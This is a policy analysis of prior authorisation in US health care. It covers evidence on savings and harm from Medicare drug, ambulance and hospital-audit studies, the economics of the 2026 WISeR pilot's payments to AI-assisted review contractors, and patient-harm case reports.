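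The cuts were smaller for classes of drugs with large expected benefits, such as those for diabetes and heart disease, which suggests some targeting. But they were slightly larger for drugs recommended by NICE, the body that judges whether drugs are worth their cost to Britain's health service, though the estimates for this comparison are too imprecise to mean much.

Most of the lost use probably came from patients who never requested approval. Medicare's data do not record requests, so Brot and colleagues assumed, based on other studies, that insurers refuse 4% of them. Of every 100 patients who would take a drug if it needed no approval, about 73 take it when approval is required. At a 4% refusal rate, 73 approvals imply 76 requests, so the insurer refused three patients and the other 24 never asked. Even at 15%, the highest rate the researchers considered, the insurer would have refused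 13 patients and 14 would never have asked.

### The money saved

The effects of single restrictions can't be added up, because a patient who gives up one restricted drug may move to another. Brot and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how patients and doctors choose among the drugs in a class, and used it to simulate a ban on prior authorisation. They estimated that the existing requirements saved $96 per person a year, or 3.6% of drug spending, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $49 to $143. The $96 is the net of $112 less spent on restricted drugs and $16 more spent on others.

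The paperwork estimate uses survey figures of $18.53 per request for the doctor's office and $3.95 for the insurer. That comes to about $10 per person a year, which leaves a net saving of $86. If each request cost $200 and insurers refused 15% of them, the paperwork would just cancel out the savings. The $10 leaves out patients' own time and repeated exchanges over the same request, but these would have to be very large to change the result. For these drugs, prior authorisation saves more than it costs to run, contrary to a common complaint.

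### What the forgone drugs were worth

The $86 is a gain to society only if patients lost less than that by going without the drugs. People who pay nothing for a drug don't reveal what it is worth to them, so Brot and colleagues studied 29,733 people who had recently joined the subsidy. Joining cut what they paid by an average of $192 per prescription, and the share who took a given drug rose by 18%.

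A straight line through those two points gives the share of people who would take a drug at each price. On that line, a charge of $441 per prescription would cut use as much as prior authorisation does. The line also implies that the most users would pay ranges from nothing to about $1,650 per prescription.

The loss to patients depends on which of them went without the drug. If prior authorisation stopped the 26.9% of users who valued it least, they would have paid between $0 and $441 for it, or about $220 on average. If it stopped users at random, they would have paid about $825 on average. The total loss across all restricted drugs was $56 per person a year in the first case and $207 in the second. Brot and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which the patients who valued the drugs most lost them.

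| Who goes without the drug | Value lost per person a year | Balance after the $86 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Those who value it least | $56 | +$30 |
| A random group | $207 | −$121 |
| Those who value it most | $358 | −$272 |

Society gains only if the screening is very good. If the screening is perfect for four-fifths of the use it prevents and random for the other fifth, society's net gain is about zero.

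The smaller cuts for high-benefit drugs suggest that screening is better than random. But if use fell mostly because requests were never made, the closest comparison is Gandhi and Shi's therapy study, in which deterrence was unrelated to patients' need. On these estimates, a net loss looks more likely than a net gain.

The estimates are uncertain. With a differently shaped demand curve, the losses are $26 and $176. Estimating a separate curve for each class of drug gives $19 and $70, both below $86, but with margins of error of hundreds of dollars. Joining the subsidy also makes substitute drugs cheaper, so the method probably overstates what patients lose. But it may also understate the loss, because patients may underestimate how much a drug helps them, and someone who can't afford $441 may still need the prescription. Even with perfect screening, the gain would disappear if the drugs were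 worth about one and a half times what patients would have paid.

Brot and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the savings "likely exceed" what patients would pay for the drugs they went without, but in the November 2024 version they called this unclear.

Patented drugs sell for far more than they cost to make, so much of the $96 saved is revenue that manufacturers lose. If the drugs cost nothing to make, society would save only the economic damage done by the taxes that pay for them, which economists commonly put at 30 to 50 cents per dollar. After subtracting the cost of paperwork, that leaves $18 to $38 per person a year, less than the $56 that patients lose under perfect screening. Brot and colleagues consider this estimate too pessimistic, since drugs cost something to make. The estimate also leaves out any research that the manufacturers' profits pay for.

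Doctors' behaviour suggests a much smaller loss. Paperwork costing about $22 reduces drug use as much as charging the patient $441. If doctors valued their patients' benefit as much as their own costs, the forgone drugs would have been worth only $1 to $5 per person a year. Brot and colleagues point out that if the true loss is large, doctors must give patients' benefit very little weight. A simpler explanation is that some patients leave the pharmacy without the drug and don't tell their doctor, who therefore never weighs its benefit against the paperwork.

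### The effect on health

Tracking patients' health would avoid the problem of pricing drugs, but the lottery is too small to measure effects on health precisely. Brot and colleagues calculated the share of each person's existing drugs that would need approval in the assigned plan, then compared people to whom the lottery gave higher and lower shares. Going from no restricted drugs to all of them lowered the risk of dying within the year by an estimated 3%, with a range from a 20% fall to a 14% rise. A 14% rise would mean about three extra deaths a year per 1,000 people whose drugs all became restricted. The estimates for hospital spending are just as imprecise.

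This leaves the effect on health unmeasured and does not show that there is none. When an early version of the paper came out, Brot-Goldberg (as Brot was then known) told the Harris School of Public Policy (2023) that it remained unclear whether the policy unduly harmed patients who ended up with no substitute.

In *Could Health Insurance Bureaucracy Be a Good Thing?*, Cliff asks what insurers would do without prior authorisation. Higher charges would also reduce use, but they would ration care by what patients can afford, whereas prior authorisation at least aims to ration it by medical need. That is a good reason to compare prior authorisation with higher charges, and not only with free and unlimited coverage, but it doesn't show whether insurers now use the right amount of it.

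### When insurers restrict every drug

Insurers had mostly restricted expensive brands that few people take, so each dollar saved required few forms. Brot and colleagues simulated extending prior authorisation to every drug that plans covered without restrictions. Drug spending fell by a further $182 per person a year, but the added paperwork cost $222, for a net loss of $40 before counting any harm to patients. Of the patients who gave up a newly restricted drug, 91% took nothing in its place, because a cheap common drug often has no cheaper alternative.

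The simulation's exact figures are unreliable because it assumes that drugs no plan has ever restricted would respond to restriction like the drugs that plans do restrict. The reason for the loss is more certain. Requiring approval for a drug like generic aspirin would mean processing millions of forms to save a few cents on each.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed usually travel to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, which cleans their blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if no other transport is safe. The trips are regular and easy to bill for, at about $270 each plus mileage. Some ambulance companies paid kickbacks to patients who could have taken a car. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on these ambulance rides between 2003 and 2017.

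In December 2014 Medicare began to require prior authorisation for repeated ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, and in January 2016 it added five more states and Washington, DC. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Taxis*, compared these places with the rest of the country before and after each date. Spending on the rides fell by 68% almost immediately and stayed down. Criminal prosecutions cut it by only 19%, and civil lawsuits had no measurable effect. A separate federal evaluation also found that prior authorisation reduced this spending.

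Refusals accounted for much of the saving. Medicare turned down 65% of requests in 2015 and around 40% in later years. The number of companies offering the rides fell by a quarter. Patients who still travelled by ambulance were sicker than earlier riders, as we would expect if the rule stopped rides for people who didn't need them.

If patients had lost transport they needed, they would have missed dialysis sessions. Eliason and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 0.6% in sessions. The limit is almost as tight for patients who had taken at least 100 rides before the rule, which is strong evidence that people still reached the clinic. The estimates for deaths are much less precise. They show no increase, but for the frequent riders a rise of about a quarter is within the margin of error.

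The programme was also cheap. Medicare's chief actuary expected a national version to cost $38 million in its first year and $29 million a year after that, while savings in the first states alone exceeded $300 million in two years. That figure excludes what patients or their families then spent on other transport, but a car costs far less than an ambulance.

### Hospital stays and physical therapy

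Medicare also checks care after patients have received it. From 2011 it greatly expanded a programme in which private firms audit hospital stays and reclaim payments for unnecessary ones, in return for a share of the money. At the peak they audited 4% of admissions. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals that fell under different audit firms, some of which audited much more aggressively than others. An increase of one percentage point in the share of admissions audited led hospitals to admit 2% fewer patients.

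Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on these audits. About 90% of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer provided, and the rest came from money the auditors took back. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, and most of that spending was in 2011.

To look for harm, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected a hospital stay from audit if it lasted past two midnights, counting from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives just after midnight must stay almost a day longer to qualify than one who arrives just before, though the two are otherwise alike. Once the rule applied, hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, by as much as 25% for those of medium severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits in that period would reveal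 a missed heart attack, but not harm that takes months to appear.

Medicare's limit on physical therapy cut therapy spending by 8%, and Gandhi and Shi found no harm to patients' health. That is reassuring about the policy as a whole, even though therapists cut back without regard to patients' needs.

### Doctors who stop taking patients

All these studies follow patients who are already in a programme, so they can miss people who cannot find a doctor. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues studied this problem in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (2023), but they examined refusals to pay doctors' bills rather than refusals to authorise care in advance. According to Brot and colleagues' summary of the result, doctors become less willing to contract with insurers that refuse more claims.

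When a doctor leaves an insurer's network, it affects all of the insurer's members, including those who never need approval for anything. The network loses good care as well as bad, because it loses every kind of treatment the doctor provides. Prior authorisation could also lead doctors to leave, since it too takes up a practice's time without pay, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Why the savings differ so much

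| Service | Effect on spending | Main source of the savings | Evidence on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Medicare plans | 3.6% less on all drugs | Probably requests never made | Inconclusive |
| Ambulance rides to dialysis | 68% less | Refusals, then companies leaving | Almost no missed dialysis; deaths uncertain |
| Hospital stays | Over $9 billion less in 2011–2015 | Stays that hospitals stopped providing | No rise in return visits within 30 days |
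| Physical therapy | 8% less | Both refusals and deterrence | No harm found |

The most favourable results come from services that officials already suspected were overused. In 2006 federal inspectors found that 20% of non-emergency ambulance trips broke Medicare's rules, and Medicare later started its prior authorisation programme in states with unusually heavy use. Government advisers had singled out short hospital stays because they were twice as profitable, relative to their cost, as longer ones. Where unnecessary requests are common, even a crude reviewer will mostly refuse requests that are unnecessary.

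Eliason and colleagues cite research by their co-author League on a case where billing rules imposed large costs on providers without reducing spending. The ambulance result is therefore weak evidence of how prior authorisation affects cancer scans.

Evidence is also missing for large parts of the system. Alpert and Sun (2025), who study drugs in Medicaid, write that causal evidence there is limited, partly because the process is so opaque. We can learn little from the four services in the table about the scans and planned operations that review companies like eviCore handle for private insurers.

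### From paper forms to software

The drug study covers years when doctors' offices mostly faxed their forms, and in the other programmes people read requests or audited files largely by hand. Software changes several of the conditions behind these results, and some of those changes could increase savings while others reduce them.

Cheaper paperwork raises the net savings from existing restrictions by at most $10 per person a year, which is what the forms cost. It matters much more for drugs that insurers do not now restrict. Extending prior authorisation to all of them would lose money at $22.48 a request and break even at about $18. In the survey that Brot and colleagues used, an electronic request cost the doctor's office $5.20. Adding the insurer's $3.95 brings the total to $9.15, and at that cost the same extension would save about $90 per person a year, but nine out of ten patients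 who gave up a drug would still get no substitute. Automation could therefore remove insurers' main financial reason to be selective, which would increase both the spending averted and the number of patients who go without a drug.

Software that makes it easier to request approval also weakens deterrence. If the pharmacy's computer could send a complete request while the patient waited, most of the 24 patients in 100 who never asked might ask. If all of them did, and the insurer still refused 4% of requests, four of the 100 would go without the drug instead of 27, and the $96 saving would shrink to about $14. To keep the whole saving, the insurer would have to refuse about 27% of requests. This calculation is rough, because some doctors don't ask when they expect a refusal, and they still wouldn't. But it means an insurer can't combine instant approvals and a low denial rate with the old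 savings.

Patients could benefit if insurers refused more requests but deterred fewer. In the therapy study, refusals matched patients' need better than deterrence did. If that holds more widely, the change might improve the choice of which care to block, and patients would at least have a decision to appeal. Any improvement in that choice depends on the software judging need as well as Medicare's reviewers did. A model trained on past decisions might also learn to refuse the patients of small practices, whose documentation was worse.

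The audits Shi studied provide some encouraging evidence, though only about hospitals' software. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install programs that compare a patient's record with the insurer's rules. The drop in after-midnight admissions came mainly from hospitals that already had such programs, and return visits did not rise. But those hospitals were checking against fixed rules, which a doctor's software can't do if the insurer keeps changing its threshold.

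Medicare also had a financial reason to stop the ambulance programme if it made patients miss dialysis, because Medicare would have paid for the hospital stays that followed. A review company on a risk contract doesn't pay those later bills, so the ambulance and hospital results probably overstate how well such a company would choose its refusals. The drug study is a better guide to these companies' incentives, because many Medicare drug plans don't pay hospital bills either. It is also the study in which the benefit to society is most in doubt.

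## The Medicare pilot that pays contractors from averted spending

In January 2026 the US government began paying six technology companies a share of the money traditional Medicare saves when they refuse care. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare has seldom expanded prior authorisation on this scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

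EviCore's contracts and thresholds became public mainly through former employees. CMS publishes WISeR's payment formula, so anyone can calculate what a contractor gains and risks with one more denial.

### What doctors have to do

The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. CMS postponed two others, including deep brain stimulation. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (KFF, 2026).

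Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* lists a different contractor for each state: Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. Cohere's chief medical officer called it "non-negotiable" that AI never denies care.

Doctors in these states must either request approval before treating a patient or treat first and have their Medicare bill reviewed afterwards. CMS calls the pilot voluntary, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that it is voluntary only for the companies that run it.

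CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the two routes. If the doctor requests approval before treatment, the contractor compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules and should answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. If the doctor treats first, Medicare holds the bill while the contractor asks for the patient's records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the contractor then has three days to decide. If the contractor refuses, Medicare does not pay for care that the patient has already had.

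A clinician must review a request before the contractor can deny it, but approvals don't require this review. Contractors may also deny requests that contain technical errors or lack documents. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer who knows the specialty. Appealing formally is harder because the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill for it and have Medicare refuse the claim.

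### The pay formula

A contractor earns nothing for an approval. For a denial that stands, CMS pays

$$F = 25\% \times B \times (1-d) \times q$$

*B*, the benchmark, is the average amount Medicare paid in the state over the previous year for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share and adjusted to current prices. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's older contractors refused on medical grounds in 2025, since those savings can't be attributed to WISeR. The multiplier *q* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's quality score. If the doctor treated the patient first, *B* is instead the amount Medicare would have paid on the actual bill.

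Some accounts put the share below 25%. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reported "as much as 20%", citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

The average nerve-stimulator service cost $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF. With a hypothetical discount of 5%, a contractor with a top quality score would earn $4,085 for refusing one.

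The adjustment to current prices matters most for skin substitutes. They cost Medicare an average of $21,200 per service in 2024, but in January 2026 CMS cut the usual rate from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to about $127. Without the adjustment, a contractor could have earned up to $5,300 for refusing a treatment that now costs roughly $1,800.

CMS withholds the fee if the doctor wins approval by resubmitting the request within 120 days. It also withholds the fee if an appeal succeeds, or takes it back if already paid. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS calculates the contractors' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A contractor therefore earns as much when a doctor gives up on treatment the patient needed as when the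 patient never needed it.

The formula also counts the full price of the refused treatment as saved. The contractor gets the same fee whether a patient who can't get a spinal injection takes cheap painkillers instead or has surgery that costs Medicare far more.

WISeR contractors earn nothing when a doctor is deterred from submitting a request, whereas a private review company with a risk contract gains from any fall in spending. WISeR contractors therefore have less reason to discourage requests. But once they have refused a request, they gain if the doctor does not try again.

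### What one more denial is worth

Suppose that doctors get a share *r* of a contractor's denials reversed, by resubmission or appeal. Let *k* be the extra cost of a denial to the contractor, including the clinician's time and the handling of resubmissions. The expected gain from one more denial is

$$(1-r)F-k$$

The table sets *k* at $100 and compares the stimulator with a spinal injection that costs Medicare $600 and would have a fee of about $143. The $100 and the $600 are invented. The table rounds amounts to the nearest $10.

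| Share of denials reversed | Gain from refusing the stimulator | Gain from refusing the injection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,170 | $10 |
| 50% | $1,940 | −$30 |
| 90% | $310 | −$90 |

A contractor makes money by refusing the stimulator even if doctors get 90% of denials reversed, but makes money by refusing the injection only if they get fewer than about 30% reversed. The formula therefore gives contractors a strong reason to refuse expensive treatments and little reason to refuse cheap ones, regardless of which are more wasteful.

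Appeals alone would hardly change these sums, since they reversed only 1.8% of traditional Medicare's prior authorisation denials in 2022. Resubmissions could reduce the fee more, because they take less effort than appeals and the doctor does not have to treat the patient first.

Losing the fee is a weak penalty for a wrongful denial. In the earlier example, care costs $3,000 and is worth $15,000 to a patient who needs it, so a wrongful denial that stands costs society $12,000. The contractor keeps a fee of up to $750 if the doctor gives up, and loses that fee and its handling costs if the doctor persists and wins.

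The quality score does little to deter wrongful denials. CMS scores each contractor every quarter, partly on whether its decisions were accurate and on time. A contractor that scores at least 85% keeps its full fees, one that scores from 60% to 84% loses 5%, and one that scores lower loses 10%. A contractor that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the loss by increasing the denials it is paid for by about 11%. Once its score is below 60%, further mistakes don't increase the penalty.

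CMS has stronger sanctions outside the formula. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. A hypothetical company earning $2 million a quarter could lose up to $40 million in future earnings if CMS removed it after the first year. Even a small chance of removal would outweigh the gain from a few doubtful denials, but only if CMS audits enough files to find them.

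### The government's case

CMS argues that traditional Medicare encourages unnecessary treatment by paying for each service, and that private insurers have used software to reduce such treatment. Its *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear coverage criteria. According to Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence*, officials said the chosen services accounted for $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion of spending on low-value care in 2022.

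CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the fee. A contractor receives at most one payment for a given patient and service but bears the cost of every resubmission, which CMS says encourages it to decide correctly the first time. This argument is reasonable for cheap services, as the injection column of the table shows, but for a $17,200 stimulator, the cost of a few more reviews is trivial compared with the fee.

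Because the pilot pays by results, taxpayers also do not pay reviewers who save nothing. Shi studied hospital audits in which firms also kept a share of the money, and found that the audits saved Medicare far more than they cost.

The Paragon Health Institute, which supports the pilot, argues that prior authorisation reduces unnecessary care. As evidence, it points out that 88% of denials go unappealed and that most reversals happen because the doctor has supplied missing paperwork. But going by the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, nearly four-fifths of wrongful denials went unappealed too.

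The possible savings are also smaller than the officials' range suggests. The pilot's services other than skin substitutes cost Medicare about $2 billion a year nationwide, so at the top of the range, about two-thirds of the low-value spending must have been on skin substitutes. CMS forecasts that the new national price will cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026, with or without WISeR. KFF therefore expects the pilot to have a modest impact in its first year.

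About a fifth of the people who use these services live in the six states, which implies that Medicare spends roughly $400 million a year there on the services other than skin substitutes. If that spending fell by 15% to 20%, in line with the early fall in use described below, Medicare would save $60 million to $80 million a year before paying the contractors. Doctors' paperwork would further reduce the gain to society.

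### The first measured effect

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic records covering more than 300 million patients. For each month from two years before the launch to six months after it, they compared how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country.

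Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services combined, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

As a check, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back on such care for some other reason, use of these services should have fallen as well. It did not change significantly.

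The raw changes, which Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, took from the paper, make this check a little less reassuring:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

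The last column is one change divided by the other, without the study's statistical adjustments. The 7% gap for the services that the pilot never covered may be chance. If it instead reflects a real difference between the two groups of states, prior authorisation reduced each kind of targeted care by about 13%, which is about a third less than the raw comparison suggests.

The effect on injections fell from 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9% in the second, while the effect on other services fell only from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that clinics and contractors may have fixed early problems, or that doctors may have learned what the forms required. Barnett said doctors appeared to be adapting rapidly, and questioned whether the extra work was justified if it made little difference to who gets care.

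Delays could produce the same pattern. If clinics would normally have given 100 injections a quarter, these results mean they gave 79 in the first quarter and 91 in the second. If six of those 91 were delayed from the first quarter, the underlying fall would be 15% in both quarters, and delays would explain all of the fading. A longer study could tell the difference, because delayed treatments can raise use only until clinics clear the backlog.

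The pay formula may explain why other services recovered less than injections. Those services include stimulators and other expensive procedures, which contractors earn more by refusing. But clinics that request injections every day also have more practice with the forms, so the difference is only weak evidence that the pay formula influences contractors' decisions.

The study does not establish that the pilot reduced low-value care, although Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health plans, describes it that way. Neprash said the key unanswered question is whether the care patients did not receive was "wasteful or necessary". A service that is low-value for most patients can still help some, and electronic records of how often doctors provide it do not show which patients went without it.

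### Denials, delays and warnings

In March 2026 EFF sued CMS for documents about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that EFF published in September, including contracts, actuaries' estimates, weekly status reports and doctors' comments.

Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, which also focus on services prone to overuse, denied 22.9% of requests in 2024. Either Virtix received unusually bad requests or it applied Medicare's rules more strictly than earlier reviewers did.

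The number of patients who went without care because of these denials is probably well below 20,000, since a contractor can refuse the same patient more than once and some doctors will have got approval by sending a missing document. Counting the patients who went without care would require linking each denial to later requests and bills. CMS already has to do this to calculate the fees, so it could publish the share of denials that stand, by contractor and service, at little extra cost. A contractor that reversed most of its own denials would be hard to defend, although the share would not be an error rate.

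Contractors also missed the 72-hour limit. EFF found that one request went unanswered for 83 days and that status reports from the first months recorded many shorter overruns. Some of the delay comes from the pilot's design, which requires Medicare's claims system to issue a tracking number for each request. According to CMS, this can take 24 to 36 hours because the system processes requests in batches.

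In the first month, hospitals and doctors reported poor communication and burdensome paperwork, according to KFF. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) summarises later complaints, including broken web portals and breakdowns in communication among doctors, the technology companies and Medicare's older contractors. Doctors also had trouble getting approval for care they believed met Medicare's rules. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who regularly has a spinal injection for back pain, told Tahir that he learned of the new requirement only after driving two and a half hours to the clinic. He had to go home and return about a month later.

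People with complaints are more likely to write to a regulator or talk to a reporter, so these accounts can't show how common the problems were. The government's own letters are better evidence that they were serious. According to Hanson, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. It later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the time limit.

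CMS was therefore monitoring the contractors for more than lateness. However, the order against Virtix concerned the speed of its decisions, as Parker Poe notes, not their accuracy. An agency can measure lateness from time stamps, but it needs clinicians to reread the files to find wrongful denials. A contractor under pressure to meet deadlines might also spend less time on each file, which would make its decisions faster but not more accurate.

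### When Ohio approved everything

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software for Ohio lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the system. It planned to approve every prior authorisation request automatically until the software was ready. The company wrote that this was "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. According to EFF, some features were still unfinished in April.

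Innovaccer gave up a possible fee each time it automatically approved a request, which counts against the simplest criticism of the pay formula, that contractors will deny whatever they can. But it had little choice, because a clinician must review every denial and the company did not yet have a working system.

The automatic approvals also make Ohio a natural experiment, because while they lasted, no patient there lost care through a contractor refusing a request made in advance. If use of the targeted services still fell, something else about the pilot must have been the cause, such as doctors not bothering to ask, clinics waiting for an answer, or fear that Medicare would refuse the bill.

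The 21% first-quarter drop in use that Neprash and Barnett reported is an average for all six states. If use in Ohio had not fallen at all and each state counted equally, the other five would have had to average a drop of about 25%. If use fell as much in Ohio as elsewhere, the contractors' refusals would have made little difference to how much care patients received, and the requirement to ask for authorisation would have caused most of the drop. Medicare would then be paying fees for denials even though its savings came mainly from the deterrent effect of having to ask.

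Such a result would also be bad news for patients if doctors dropped useful and useless requests alike, as in Gandhi and Shi's therapy study. A much smaller fall in Ohio would mean that refusals, and therefore the accuracy of the contractors' decisions, mattered more.

The comparison is complicated because doctors may not have known that Innovaccer was approving everything, so fear of a refusal could still have deterred them. Automatic approval was not always quick either. One respondent to a survey about Innovaccer reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number while patients had to cancel operations. A fall in Ohio's use would therefore reflect both deterrence and administrative failure. Comparing use before and after Innovaccer began real reviews would help to separate the two effects, because refusals would start then while any backlog should be shrinking.

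The Ohio episode also limits what the *JAMA* study can show about artificial intelligence. At least one of the six contractors began without a working review system, and EFF notes that little is known about the models the contractors use. The study's title refers to "AI-enabled" prior authorisation, but the study measures the effect of introducing a prior authorisation requirement, which might have reduced care by as much if it had been enforced by fax and human reviewers.

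### Congress and the pilot's future

Opponents in Congress have tried several times to stop the pilot. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment to bar spending on it, but the budget law signed in February 2026 left the amendment out. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to overturn the pilot. Democrats had asked CMS for more data on it in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). By November a House Democratic task force was recommending its abolition.

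Critics also object to the timing. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the government announced WISeR within days of celebrating a promise by private insurers to require prior authorisation less often. The two policies may be consistent, since private insurers require approval for far more services than traditional Medicare does.

In December 2026 the pilot is still running in all six states. CMS has started to introduce exemptions for doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and have 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due to take effect in Washington on 6 July, with other states to follow each quarter, according to the National Law Review.

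Exemptions should reduce paperwork for doctors whose requests are rarely refused. But the contractor's own decisions determine who qualifies, and it can earn no fee from an exempt doctor. CMS limits this conflict of interest by forbidding contractors to require an approval rate above 90%, though a doctor can still fall short because the contractor wrongly refused good requests. In Washington, where Virtix at first denied more than half of requests, many doctors would have struggled to reach 90% on their early results.

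CMS may also extend the pilot to other care. In an internal plan from June 2025, which is among the records that EFF obtained, CMS lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions and acknowledges that some requests would need urgent decisions. A decision that misses the three-day limit usually means more days in pain for a patient who needs a back injection, but it could affect whether cancer treatment works. Because cancer treatment is more expensive, contractors would also earn more for each refusal.

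## Clinical studies, surveys and case reports on harm to patients

Neprash and Barnett could count the spinal injections that patients in the Medicare pilot stopped getting, but not the patients whose back problems got worse. To measure harm, researchers have to follow patients after the insurer's decision and compare them with similar patients who got the care. Much of this research covers drugs, because pharmacy records show when a patient first tried to fill a prescription and when they received the drug.

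A denial can harm patients if they go without the care, get it late, or get a less effective substitute. Some patients pay for the care themselves and cut back on something else. Others give up during the wait, even though the insurer would eventually have approved it.

Trilliant Health's *Pharmacy Utilization Management Expands* (2026) describes a study of 205,896 prescriptions for branded drugs that insurers first rejected because they lacked prior authorisation. Insurers approved 7% on the day the patient first tried to fill the prescription. Later decisions took a median of six days, and insurers eventually approved 54%. For the other 46%, patients had to switch drugs, pay the full price or go without. Even after insurers approved pills for blood cancer, many patients in a study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) never filled the prescription, and the researchers pointed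 to the costs patients still had to pay.

### The death of Little John Cupp

In autumn 2021 Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old from Ohio, became short of breath and could sleep only sitting up. An ultrasound showed that his heart was pumping poorly. His doctor asked for approval to insert a catheter, a thin tube, to check for blocked arteries. EviCore, which reviewed the request for UnitedHealthcare, refused twice. The doctor instead ordered a nuclear stress test, which shows how well blood flows through the heart, and eviCore approved it. According to ProPublica, catheterisation generally costs around $3,500 and the stress test about $315.

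Cupp had the stress test on 2 March 2022, almost three months after the first refusal. It showed that his heart was pumping even less blood than the ultrasound had shown. He died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours later.

ProPublica asked four heart experts to review Cupp's case. Three thought the catheterisation was appropriate, and one noted that Cupp was diabetic and overweight and showed signs of an earlier heart attack. The fourth would have started with the stress test because Cupp had not complained of chest pain. One expert said the catheterisation might have saved Cupp's life if done when his doctor first ordered it.

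The experts split three to one on whether the refusal was right, but they were not judging whether it caused his death. The refusal caused his death only if the catheter would have revealed a treatable blockage, doctors would have treated it before March, and the treatment would have prevented the cardiac arrest. To illustrate with invented figures, if each step had a 60% chance, the chance of all three would be about 22%, so a refusal can be plainly wrong and still probably not be the cause of a death. The experts also knew that he had died, which makes a test look more necessary than it did beforehand. The case was also unlikely to be typical, because a patient who recovered after the same refusal would not have been the subject of an article.

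The delay is harder to defend than the refusal. If the stress test was the right first step, Cupp needed it in December, and its result might have led to a catheterisation well before March. Some of the delay came from his doctor's decision to try medication and request the same procedure again. But when a company judges each request separately, even a correct refusal can leave a sick patient without any test for three months.

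### Interrupted cancer drugs

Michael Anne Kyle and Nancy Keating of Harvard Medical School used Medicare drug claims from 2010 to 2020 to study people who regularly took one of 11 cancer pills and whose plan began to require prior authorisation for it at the start of a year. They compared these patients with others who took such pills but whose plans did not change the rules.

The Hospitalist reported that the new requirement delayed the next refill by an average of ten days. The chance of a delay of more than 30 days was 22% after a rule change and 7% without one. Patients facing the new rule were also more likely to stop taking the drug.

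These patients had each filled at least three monthly prescriptions shortly before the change. Their doctors had already judged the drug necessary and their plan had been paying for it, so the usual defence of prior authorisation, that it catches poor prescribing at the start, hardly applies. However, the study measured refills rather than survival. The harm from a missed month depends on the cancer, and some of the patients who stopped may have been benefiting little from the drug.

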